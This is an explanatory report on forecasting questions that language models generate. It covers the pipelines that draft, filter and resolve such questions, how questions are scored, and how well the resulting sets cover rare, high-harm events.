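# Forecasting questions written by language models, and how well they cover tail risks

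## What is a forecasting question, and why have language models write them?

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with written rules for deciding its answer by a set date. Forecasters answer it with a probability. After that date, somebody checks what happened and scores the forecasts. Forecasting websites and betting markets depend on such questions, and AI developers use them to test and train models that predict events. Language models now write many of these questions, mainly because people cannot write enough.

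The written rules separate a forecasting question from ordinary speculation. In its *FAQ*, Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of thousands of forecasters, rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Everyone can agree on that score when it appears, though the question is much narrower.

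### How a worry becomes a question

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024) turns the worry about a war over Taiwan into a question that forecasters can get right or wrong. The background after the title covers China's threats, its military drills around the island, and Taiwan's 92% share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. Background helps forecasters but should not affect the answer. Metaculus also resolves questions by their resolution criteria alone.

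RAND's criteria define each verb in the title. An invasion is an attempt to land on, occupy or capture the main island, and a blockade uses ships or planes to stop people and goods from moving in or out. Neither has to succeed. An attack counts only if it hits a target on the main island, and cyberattacks do not count. The source of truth, the evidence that settles the answer, is reputable news reporting.

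A question also needs three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date and stops on the close date, and by the resolution date it should be clear whether the event happened. RAND opened its question on July 29, 2024, with a six-month window.

By this point, the question leaves out much of the original worry. China could seize an outlying island or cripple Taiwan's power grid with a cyberattack, and the question could still resolve No. Worse, a Yes doesn't indicate the scale of the conflict. A single missile hitting an empty airstrip would resolve the question Yes. So would the failed invasion that the German Marshall Fund (2026) describes, which lasts several months and causes roughly 200,000 casualties across four countries, or a war that killed millions.

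Other writers have turned the same worry into different questions. Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders bet money and the price serves as a probability. Its rule covers an offensive to control any portion of Taiwan, including inhabited outlying islands, as copied in Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*. In November 2025, Metaculus listed two related questions alongside *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* by casens (2022). Forecasters gave a 40% chance to a full-scale blockade before 2030 and a 13% chance to China controlling at least half of Taiwan by then.

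A probability of war over Taiwan means little unless the question specifies the period as well as the event. At one point in 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 5% on a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by 2026, 20% by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035. For the six months from late November 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was 1%, even though RAND also counts blockades and single strikes.

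Resolving a question means deciding its answer once the date has passed, which is sometimes impossible. Metaculus once asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, with a threshold of 100 soldiers, but no clear evidence settled the count. Another question asked about a Russian "general mobilization", and its criteria did not fit the partial mobilisation that Russia then ordered. Metaculus labels a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "annulled" when the question itself is flawed. Forecasters get no score either way, so for most purposes both count as annulled.

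Some questions have a clear way to resolve Yes but no way to resolve No. Metaculus asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A credible report could have shown that this happened, but no source existed that could show it hadn't. Metaculus annuls such questions even when the event does occur, because forecasters would otherwise learn that only Yes predictions are ever rewarded.

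### Who uses the questions

Metaculus and Polymarket publish questions for people who want to know what is likely to happen. Other people use questions to build benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing AI systems. Metaculus (2026) runs a tournament for forecasting bots three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions a season. It also runs a smaller one every two weeks, with about 60 questions that software writes and resolves without human help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents 287, of which AI agents wrote 254. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settled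 it on August 13.

Developers also use forecasting questions to train models. A model makes forecasts, software compares them with the outcomes, and the training process rewards the better ones. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a training run on 52,183 questions that a language model had drafted from news articles. Training questions can have answers other than yes or no. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tells a model to write questions with answers of one to three words, such as the name of a prizewinner.

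*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) counts more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket alone, but a model trained on text from after an event may have learned the outcome, and a model with web search can look it up. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore kept only those questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that would resolve after the relevant stage of data collection or training, and added synthetic questions of its own. Old markets also cover what traders wanted to bet on, which may not be what a benchmark designer wants to test.

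### Scores, and why it takes so many questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* points out that if one model gives an event a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.95, both have made the same yes-or-no prediction. A useful score therefore has to take the probability into account. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.80² = 0.64 if it does not.

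The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* puts a minus sign in front, so that here too lower is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.80 scores 0.22 after a Yes and 1.61 after a No. A forecast of 0.99 followed by a No scores 4.61. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic score has no ceiling, so it punishes confident errors much more heavily. (The difference matters a great deal for rare events.)

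Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they actually believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the short proof for the Brier score. If an event has true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second is luck, which no forecaster can remove.

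The same formula shows why small question sets are of little use. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.1² = 0.01 per question. On a single question, though, the better forecaster scores 0.07 better than the other if the answer is Yes and 0.13 worse if it is No. The standard deviation of this difference is about nine times the expected advantage. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that each question gives "only a single draw" from the distribution the forecaster is trying to describe.

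How many questions would settle the matter? Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive a sample size for showing that a forecaster beats the market price, and their method works for any two forecasters. They allow a 5% chance of declaring an advantage that does not exist and demand an 80% chance of finding one that does. On those terms, the 70% and 60% forecasters need about 520 questions to be told apart. For events near even odds, and forecasts that differ from the market by 15 percentage points, the paper's own figures are:

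| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same ceasefire talks are not, so real sets need to be larger.

The Metaculus Journal article reports similar results from simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and increasingly noisy rivals. With 100 questions, even a fairly large gap in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. A rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives a real example, in which a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of bots by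 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an 18.8-point lead to a 1-point deficit. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

People are slow to produce questions at this scale. On Metaculus, moderators review and edit each proposal, and they limit the number of questions so that each gets enough attention. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are still annulled. An expert they hired to look up answers took an average of 13 minutes per question with AI assistance. At that rate, 1,500 questions would take about 325 hours. Their system of language models, which drafts questions from news articles and company reports and discards the weak ones, produced 1,499 questions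 in six days.

### What counts as a tail risk

A tail risk is an event that is unlikely within the question's time window but would do very great harm. Forecasters usually estimate its probability by starting from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable periods. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that killed more than a million people in a year. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one more in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The group then weighed reasons to lower or raise that estimate, such as better treatments and growing antibiotic resistance, and settled on 22%.

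If a pandemic has a 22% chance of occurring within ten years, and that risk is spread evenly, the chance in any three months is about 0.6%. Many benchmark questions run for three months or less, so a pandemic can be a tail risk in those questions even when it is a leading risk for a government planning ten years ahead.

Severity needs its own thresholds, and forecasters have used at least three. Samotsvety used more than a million direct deaths in a single year. The other two come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). As Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe it, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

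| Severity | Threshold | Example forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | Over 1 million direct deaths in one year | Natural pandemic: 22% in ten years (Samotsvety) |
| A tenth of humanity | Over 10% of people die within five years | Any cause: 0.85% by 2030, 9.05% by 2100 (superforecasters) |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Any cause: 0.01% by 2030, 1% by 2100 (superforecasters) |

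A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so we can learn little about that level from a question about a million deaths. The probabilities are also much less settled than the thresholds. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among the tournament's superforecasters and 12% among its AI experts. Samotsvety's members gave probabilities from 1% to 40% that AI would cause a million deaths in a single year within the next decade.

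A tail risk is an event that is both unlikely and very harmful. Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether Coco Gauff would be named the women's tennis tour's player of the year for 2025. Even if her chances had been one in a thousand, this would not have been a tail risk, because the award would have harmed nobody. Several common diseases each kill more than a million people every year, but those deaths are not a tail risk either, because nobody doubts that they will happen again. The Brier score does not account for harm, so it gives a 0.1% forecast about a tennis award the same score as a 0.1% forecast about an invasion when the outcome is the same.

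A question set can therefore be large, clearly worded and correctly resolved even if all the improbable events it covers are harmless. Neither its annulment rate nor the scores of the models tested on it would reveal this gap. This report examines whether question sets written by language models cover the events that would matter most.

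## How does a language model turn a text into a forecasting question?

Most systems that write forecasting questions start from a news article. A language model can write a question about what will happen next, which can't be answered until later. Or it can write a question about something the article reports, as people might have asked it a month earlier. Software can also produce questions without a language model, by filling the blanks in a fixed sentence with names, numbers and dates from a database. The choice of method determines how soon the answers are available and what kinds of events the questions can cover.

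### Why not just ask for questions?

A language model can write a hundred forecasting questions within a minute, but many of them will be alike. When Bosse and colleagues asked models to generate topics unaided, the models tended to repeat themselves unless considerable effort went into prompting them for variety. Some topics were too broad for a precise question, and others were unrealistic because models have limited knowledge of current events.

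FutureSearch's system begins with a seed, a text that suggests a subject for the question. The seed can be almost any text that describes a current or expected event. It ties the question to real events, and whoever picks the seeds controls what the questions are about.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used an earlier method that gave the model much less information. Its prompt supplied a category, some tags and six example questions, and told OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a question for each tag that suited the category. Tags add variety but give the model no information about recent events. This mattered less for that paper because it tests whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, which can be checked without knowing the outcomes. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an event happening and 60% to it not happening has made a mistake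 whatever happens. A benchmark that scores forecasts against real outcomes needs questions that are still undecided when the forecasts are made and whose answers can be known later.

Bosse and colleagues collected 2,500 seeds. Of these, 1,800 were news articles from GDELT, a project that gathers and analyses news from around the world. The team chose articles that covered varied types of event and places, all referring to events of the previous two weeks. Another 200 articles, at most five days old, came from Media Cloud, a similar project. The team did not select articles from either source by topic. The last 500 seeds were explanations of revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035 from a stock-picking tool called Stockfisher, with one explanation for each company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms.

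### Asking what happens next

To draft questions, FutureSearch gives each seed to an agent, which here means a language model that can search the web, read the results and search again before it answers. The prompt is written in the voice of a Metaculus administrator who is planning a tournament and reading articles for inspiration. FutureSearch asks the agent for up to seven draft questions per seed and encourages it to do research beyond the article. The 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 drafts, an average of about 5.6 each.

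Web search was essential. In earlier trials without it, models wrote plausible-looking questions that made no sense, such as whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. They also made up sources for the answers.

A draft has a clear subject but is still too vague to resolve. A second agent follows a very detailed prompt to rewrite it with a title, a background section and resolution criteria. A question about whether Putin and Zelensky will meet, for example, has to define "meeting". "War" is hard to define, so the prompt includes a substitute that is easier to check, such as whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Each question also needs a start date, a time zone and an answer that a person could find in about ten minutes.

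The rules about sources are also strict. The agent doesn't have to name a source when it asks whether the Dalai Lama will die by a certain date, because every major newspaper would report his death. But it may not ask whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report" by some consultancy, because the consultancy may never publish that figure or may publish it months too late. One finished question is whether Iran would give formal notice between October 15 and December 31, 2025, that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X.

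Rewriting can change a question a good deal. The prompt calls faithfulness to the draft "desirable", but puts the quality of the result first and tells the agent to move numerical thresholds to make the outcome less certain. (Both prompts also give a range within which a good forecast should fall.)

All 14,073 drafts went through this step, and then the filters removed most of them. Each filter is another agent with a single job:

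- The quality filter checks whether more research should lead to a better forecast. A coin toss fails. The price of Bitcoin is acceptable but dull, because options prices already contain most of the answer. A close election is good.
- The ambiguity filter checks the definitions, dates and thresholds, and estimates whether ten people reading the same source would agree on the answer.
- The resolvability filter tries to open the source and read the current value. If an agent can't do this now, another agent probably won't manage it in three months.

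The first two filters grade each question as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and a question needs "great" from both to pass. The third passes a question only if it is more than 95% confident that an agent could find the answer. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions, but the team decided not to remove any on that basis.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 2,500 |
| Drafts, all rewritten in full | 14,073 |
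| Questions left after filtering and removing duplicates | 1,499 |

Filtering and removing duplicates cut 89% of the questions. Bosse and colleagues argue that it makes sense to write far more questions than needed and discard most of them, because checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. This argument is probably right for flaws such as a missing time zone or a dead link, but less obviously right for judgments of a question's quality, because the judging agents are also language models and may miss the same flaws as the drafting agent.

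Using news as seeds produces duplicate questions, because many articles cover the same story. FutureSearch converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped questions whose embeddings were close together. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then looked for true duplicates within each group.

Nobody knew the answers when the questions were written. In the second half of January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 resolved any disagreements. The first drafts dated from September 27, so the whole process took almost four months. That delay is acceptable for a benchmark, but it is a serious problem for developers who want to train a model on tens of thousands of questions and then repeat this with the next model.

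### Starting from the answer

In back-generation, the writer finds a report of an event that has already happened and phrases a question as if the outcome were still unknown, so there is no wait for the answer. This works for testing language models because training text that stops in 2024 doesn't include the outcome of an event from March 2025, provided that the question doesn't give the answer away and the model can't look it up.

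People wrote forecasting questions from news articles before language models did. For *ForecastQA* (2020), researchers picked news articles from 2019 at random and paid workers to write questions whose answers would have been forecasts before the article appeared. The workers marked the answer and the evidence for it, and made up wrong answers for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers then hid the article from the models they tested. In 2024 Hui Dai and colleagues used a language model to write the questions for their benchmark Daily Oracle, which still gave forecasters a few outcomes to choose from.

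*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduced the OpenForesight training set in December 2025. Its questions don't list possible outcomes, so the forecaster has to come up with a name or a place. One reason for this format is that a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so training on them often rewards bad reasoning. Another is that the most important events may be ones that nobody thought to list.

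The articles come from Common Crawl's news archive, which stores monthly snapshots of news sites. A search engine would have been riskier because, even when it filters by date, it can return an old article that an editor has since updated, and later events can influence the ranking of the results. The training set uses English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, *Deutsche Welle* and the *Irish Times*. Reuters and the Associated Press are missing because they block this kind of collection.

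| Stage | Number | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 248,321 | |
| Draft questions, three per article | 744,963 | 100% |
| Passed the validity checks | 295,274 | 40% |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Left after removing leaked answers | 150,500 | 20% |
| Left after filtering by type of answer | 62,279 | 8% |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions per article, each with a background note, resolution criteria and an answer copied word for word from the text. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checks that the article supports both the question and the answer, that the question is forward-looking, and that the answer is definite and was available by the date of publication. Six in ten questions fail, most often because the article does not clearly show that the stated answer is correct. Four in ten articles have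 no questions left after these checks. If several questions from one article pass, Llama 4 Maverick keeps only the one it rates best.

Unlike forward-looking questions, these questions can give away their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed not to reveal the answer, but more than 40% of the selected questions, or over 60,000, contained it outright. Llama 4 Maverick fixed about 90% of these cases by rewriting the offending passages in more general terms or rejecting the question, and a plain text search for the answer caught the rest. The whole step removed only 6,760 questions, because most could be rewritten. An exact search will find a politician's name, but it will miss a hint such as the job the politician held at the time.

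The largest later cut removed questions with numerical answers. These made up well over half of the questions left before that cut, even though the recipe calls for answers that are names or places.

To test the effect of filtering, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions. With 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. With 30,000 questions that had been filtered for leaked answers, it improved, and with only 10,000 that had passed every filter, it improved more. Some of that extra gain could be due to the source, because all 10,000 came from *Forbes*, but the source is a much less plausible explanation for the harm from leaked answers.

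Dates are another weak point. A newspaper may report an event weeks late or mention an old one in passing, so a question that seems to be about next month can really be about last month. OpenForesight uses the earlier of the date the model proposes and the article's publication date. This doesn't catch every case, and the researchers decided that more thorough checks would cost too much for the training set.

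The researchers were more careful with the questions they used for testing, and did not rely on automation alone. They started with 1,000 questions, drawn equally from five other news outlets and written by a stronger model, o4-mini-high. A model with web search tried to answer them, and the researchers dropped the 15% it got wrong as possibly unanswerable. The same model then searched for the earliest date on which each answer was public, and this step removed many more. The researchers reviewed the rest by hand and kept 302.

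### One article, two questions

On July 17, 2025, Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister, and *The Guardian* covered the day in a live blog. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* prints the question a model wrote from the blog: who will be confirmed as the new prime minister by July 17? The question comes with a one-sentence background note that parliament is due to vote. The answer must be a full name, and an official announcement from parliament settles it.

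Because Svyrydenko's appointment had already happened, FutureSearch's method would look for something still undecided. The following example is invented but follows the rules in the prompts. An agent might first draft "Will the new government hold together?" and a second agent might turn this into "Between August 1 and October 31, 2025 (UTC), will Ukraine's parliament dismiss a member of Svyrydenko's cabinet?" The criteria would have to define whether a resignation or a move to another post counts as a dismissal. The background would list the ministers and explain how secure each one seemed. After October 31, an agent would check the parliamentary record.

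| | Back-generated | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who becomes prime minister | Whether a minister is dismissed |
| Answer | Svyrydenko | Unknown at the time of writing |
| Wait for the answer | None | Three and a half months |
| Typical fault | The wording reveals the outcome | Nobody can settle the outcome |

The printed question also contains a leak that the checks were not built to find. It doesn't name Svyrydenko, but its criteria give July 17 as the date of the vote and its results. This removes some of the original uncertainty, because a forecaster learns that the vote goes ahead on schedule and that somebody wins it. The forecasting models in the paper only saw news articles that were at least a month older than the answer, and a month before July 17 it may not have been clear that Ukraine was about to change its prime minister.

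The forward-looking question can't leak the answer in this way, because the agent wrote it before the outcome was known. It can also resolve No if nothing happens, whereas the back-generated question presupposes that something happened.

### Filling in a template

Some questions can be generated from a template, without a person or a language model writing each one. For example, a short program can fill in "Will the share price of [company] be higher on [date] than on [earlier date]?" for 500 companies and twelve monthly dates, producing 6,000 questions. The same program can look up the prices later and record the answers. These questions contain no leaked answers or invented sources, and people rarely argue about their wording.

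*ForecastBench* (2024) uses this method for part of its question bank. It combines questions people wrote for prediction markets and forecasting sites with questions software makes from regularly updated datasets. Its software adds new questions and outcomes automatically. A language model, GPT-4o mini, has the minor role of sorting the questions by subject and removing low-quality ones.

Bosse and colleagues criticise questions generated from recurring data as either trivial or closely related. They were presenting a rival method, but the second criticism is hard to dispute. For example, share prices tend to rise and fall together, so 500 questions about 500 companies on the same day are far from independent.

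A template can also only produce questions about things that somebody records in a table. A template that draws on a database of Ukraine's daily exchange rates for 2025 can't produce a question about the next prime minister unless the database also tracks prime ministers. FutureSearch's agents, by contrast, generated a question about whether any of the main decisions at the COP30 climate summit would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels", which probably no dataset records.

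Still, the two methods overlap. The same agents asked whether US border officials would report seizing at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in November 2025, and whether coal would supply at least 16% of American electricity in October. A program with access to the official statistics could have written either question. Regularly published statistics suit both agents and programmers because the answer is sure to appear. FutureSearch's instructions gently steer agents away from such questions, and suggest asking whether regulators will approve a particular drug instead of how many drugs they will approve.

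### What platforms automate now

Metaculus began with the simpler method. Shortly before the January 2026 season, it wrote in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* that MiniBench, its fortnightly tournament for forecasting bots, took its questions from public data such as stock prices, Google search trends and economic statistics from the FRED database. It planned to add questions written by language models "eventually". Either method would allow the full automation that Metaculus described in May 2026.

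Metaculus expects automation to make the results slightly noisier. On its *MiniBench* page, it says it gives up "some question quality" for speed, mentioning length and diversity. Developers get a score for a new bot within weeks instead of months. For its main seasonal tournament, which offers $50,000 in prizes compared with MiniBench's $1,000, Metaculus uses questions from its regular site and others made specially for the tournament.

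NPR's *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show* reported in June 2026 that Meta was developing a prediction market app called Arena, in which people would bet play money from a daily allowance. The internal documents that NPR obtained describe bets on the news and on topics trending online. FutureSearch and OpenForesight use much the same material as seeds, except that Arena's also reflects what is popular.

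A smaller project has already put model-written questions on a market. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a 13-stage system that runs on FutureSearch's software but draws its questions from research instead of the daily news. Its sources include a report on AI agents capable of cyberattacks and a study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Some sources aren't papers, such as a podcast interview about biological weapons and a page about a fellowship in AI governance.

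The system splits a long document into pieces of about 16,000 characters, at section breaks where it can. For each piece, an agent looks for claims that could turn out to be false and drafts ten questions from them, and the system keeps the best two. A quality filter then scores these questions for uncertainty, available data and difficulty, and a second filter ranks those that pass by priority. The system then removes duplicates, rewrites the remaining questions and checks them much as FutureSearch does.

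Hillebrandt then adds a stage that FutureSearch's pipeline lacks. One agent reviews each question as a critical expert would, while another searches for loopholes, extreme outcomes and sources that might disappear. If either finds a serious problem, a third agent repairs the question or drops it. Usually, 60% to 80% of questions pass unchanged.

The report on cyberattacks yielded 75 drafts. The quality filter left 15, the priority filter left 5, and the remaining checks left 3. Across all six projects, 16 questions survived. Hillebrandt reports more than 300 drafts in total and a reduction of about 95%, but the five projects with published counts add up to only 122 drafts. The 16 surviving questions equal 13% of that number, which is close to FutureSearch's 11%.

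Removing duplicates was harder than expected because Hillebrandt's default method compares the spelling of questions, not their meaning, and forecasting questions look alike. Most begin with "Will" and end with a date. At one setting, the final report flagged 82 of the 120 possible pairs among 16 questions as possible duplicates. A stricter setting flagged two pairs, and Hillebrandt kept both because questions from different sources may differ in useful ways.

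Processing a question, including several rounds of forecasting, costs between $1 and $2 with the cheapest model and about $20 with the most capable one. A script can then post the questions to Manifold, a prediction market. It shortens each title to 120 characters, checks whether a similar market exists, and sets the opening price to the system's own forecast, which traders can bet against. By April 2026 it had created six markets, on biosecurity, AI governance and the automation of AI research. Their seeds were about serious dangers, so these questions are closer to tail risks than most questions generated from two weeks of news. They also take longer to settle, with deadlines in late 2027, so the forecasts can't be checked against outcomes yet.

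## How good are the questions that models write?

The 1,499 questions that survived FutureSearch's filters are about as easy to resolve as those on Metaculus, and stronger models get better scores on them, but outside forecasters rejected a quarter of the sample they saw. A question writer who tested four ordinary chatbots thought much less of their questions, though the chatbots were answering a single prompt and their questions didn't go through any of those filters.

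### Can the questions be resolved?

The team hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions, picked at random, and compared the results with the answers its own agents had recorded. The expert decided that 3 of the 100 should be annulled. From this, FutureSearch estimates that about 3.9% of the whole set can't be resolved, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. (The estimate is above 3% because the method adds one imaginary flawed question and one imaginary sound one before dividing, which gives 4/102.)

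In all three cases the problem was missing data. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures. For the other two questions, the criteria relied on sources that didn't publish the data needed. The resolvability filter should have caught these two.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system beats Metaculus, where about 8% of questions are annulled. The evidence is fairly thin, because 8% is just inside the interval for their system's own rate. Metaculus questions can also stay open for years, so there is more time for a source to disappear or a definition to stop working, while the system's questions ran for three months at most. It's safer to say that the two are about equally good, which is still impressive for questions that no person edited.

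The expert also found that 4 of the 100 recorded answers were wrong, a problem known as label noise. Two were answers to questions that the agents should have annulled, one was a Yes that should have been a No, and one was the reverse. The same method gives an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%) for the full set, or about 73 of the 1,499 answers.

The agents annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions. Judging by the expert's sample, nearly 60 should have been annulled, so roughly 50 questions with no valid answer probably have one on record. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents would have annulled none on their own. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the questions that the Gemini agents disagreed about.

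Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) removed 82 questions, or 5.5%, when they reused the set for Bench to the Future 2 in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. They dropped any question with ambiguous criteria, a risk of a wrong answer, or an outcome that people could have known before the question was asked. They also removed some because the dates for writing the question, saving the web pages and resolving it did not match, so 82 is not a count of badly written questions.

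### What outside forecasters thought

A question can be resolvable and still not be worth forecasting, so the team asked outside forecasters to sort 149 of the questions into three groups. The forecasters accepted 75.2%. They gave 16.8% a "soft reject", meaning the question would resolve but was trivial or uninteresting, and 8.1% a "hard reject", meaning it was ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully.

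The published counts are 122, 25 and 12, which add up to 159. The percentages match the counts only if the first count is 112, so 122 is almost certainly a typing error.

Experienced forecasters rejected one in four of these questions, although two filters had graded them all "great". This suggests that language models judge questions more leniently than experienced forecasters do. But the forecasters rated only generated questions, so they might have rejected a quarter of Metaculus's questions too. A hard reject is also only a prediction that a question will fail. Forecasters expected 8.1% of the questions to fail, and the expert who looked up answers annulled 3 out of 100. With samples this small, the two results don't contradict each other.

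The team read through the set and found one kind of weak question, which asks whether, within three months, a large institution will do something it has announced. FutureSearch says the answer is almost always No, because governments and the EU work slowly. Examples include deadlines for new EU policies and whether Canada Post and its union would ratify their agreements by a given date. The prompts asked for questions that could plausibly go either way, and these presumably looked as if they could.

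### Do stronger models get better scores?

The team had five models forecast the full set. If the recorded answers were random, or if every question were a coin toss, a strong model would score no better than a weak one. The last row of the table shows the calculated score for a hypothetical forecaster who gives every question a 29% chance of Yes, the share of questions that resolved that way.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score |
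|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |
| Always 29% | None | 0.207 |

As expected, larger models ranked ahead of smaller ones from the same family. The ranking was also stable, with Gemini 3 Pro coming first every time the team redrew the question set at random, which they did 10,000 times. The first three rows are the cleanest comparison because those models all worked from the same research. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reflects both better forecasting and different research.

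Extra effort seemed to help too. An agent broke each of 500 of the questions into three to five smaller ones, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Given these forecasts, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better with them than without them in 94.4% of the random redraws.

So most of the recorded answers must be right, and a forecaster with better research or judgment does better on the set as a whole. But this is weak evidence that any single question is good, because the ranking would probably stay the same even if a tenth of the questions were worthless. Gemini 3 Pro also helped produce both the forecasts and the recorded answers, which could inflate its score if it makes the same mistake in both. The effect is probably small, since the expert found only two reversed answers in 100.

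Liptay and colleagues repeated the exercise on their 1,417 questions with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129, compared with 0.138 for its predecessor with the same prompt and research. When each model did its own research from saved web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored best at 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143 and GPT-5.4 at 0.151. A more elaborate system, which used methods such as averaging several runs and correcting for past biases, scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions.

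One good model-written question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president had said the next phase "will be total". The Opus 4.6 agent put the probability at 72%. But at the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide on a longer strike, and negotiations had made progress on five of its seven demands. The elaborate system gave 30%. The union suspended the strike on October 22 and signed a deal in December, so the question resolved No. Forecasters had to work out whether the union was planning a longer strike or only threatening one, and an hour of reading would have helped.

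Other questions are harder to judge. The same researchers took 200 that Gemini 3 Pro had found difficult and ran the Opus 4.6 agent on each one eight times. For 45% of them, every run gave the recorded outcome a probability below 50%. The researchers offer three possible explanations: the saved pages lacked the necessary information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely happened. A wrong recorded answer would produce the same result, and filtering beforehand can only reduce the number of wrong answers.

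As of December 2026, all of these models are at least a generation old, and the questions aren't a fair test of newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 has training data up to January 2026, and Liptay and colleagues report that it seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. Testing a current model this way requires new questions.

### Four chatbots and a war

*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) gives the harshest assessment of model-written questions. Ryan Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, a forecasting company. He and a colleague used a detailed prompt, which the colleague wrote, to ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler chose the war because questions about it take some judgment to write, unlike questions about share prices or interest rates.

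All four chatbots made mistakes, and each mistake has a rough counterpart among the safeguards that FutureSearch built into its system:

| Chatbot | What Adler found | Nearest safeguard in the agent system |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Favoured questions about UN action, which Russia can veto | The outcome must be uncertain |
| Gemini | Assumed that exact casualty figures and positions were available; gave inconsistent rules about sources | An agent tries to read the source |
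| Claude | Set a 50% threshold for sanctions with no way to measure them | An agent checks definitions and thresholds |
| Grok | Assumed too much data, and often asked what could only be settled long after the fighting | Every question has a fixed deadline |

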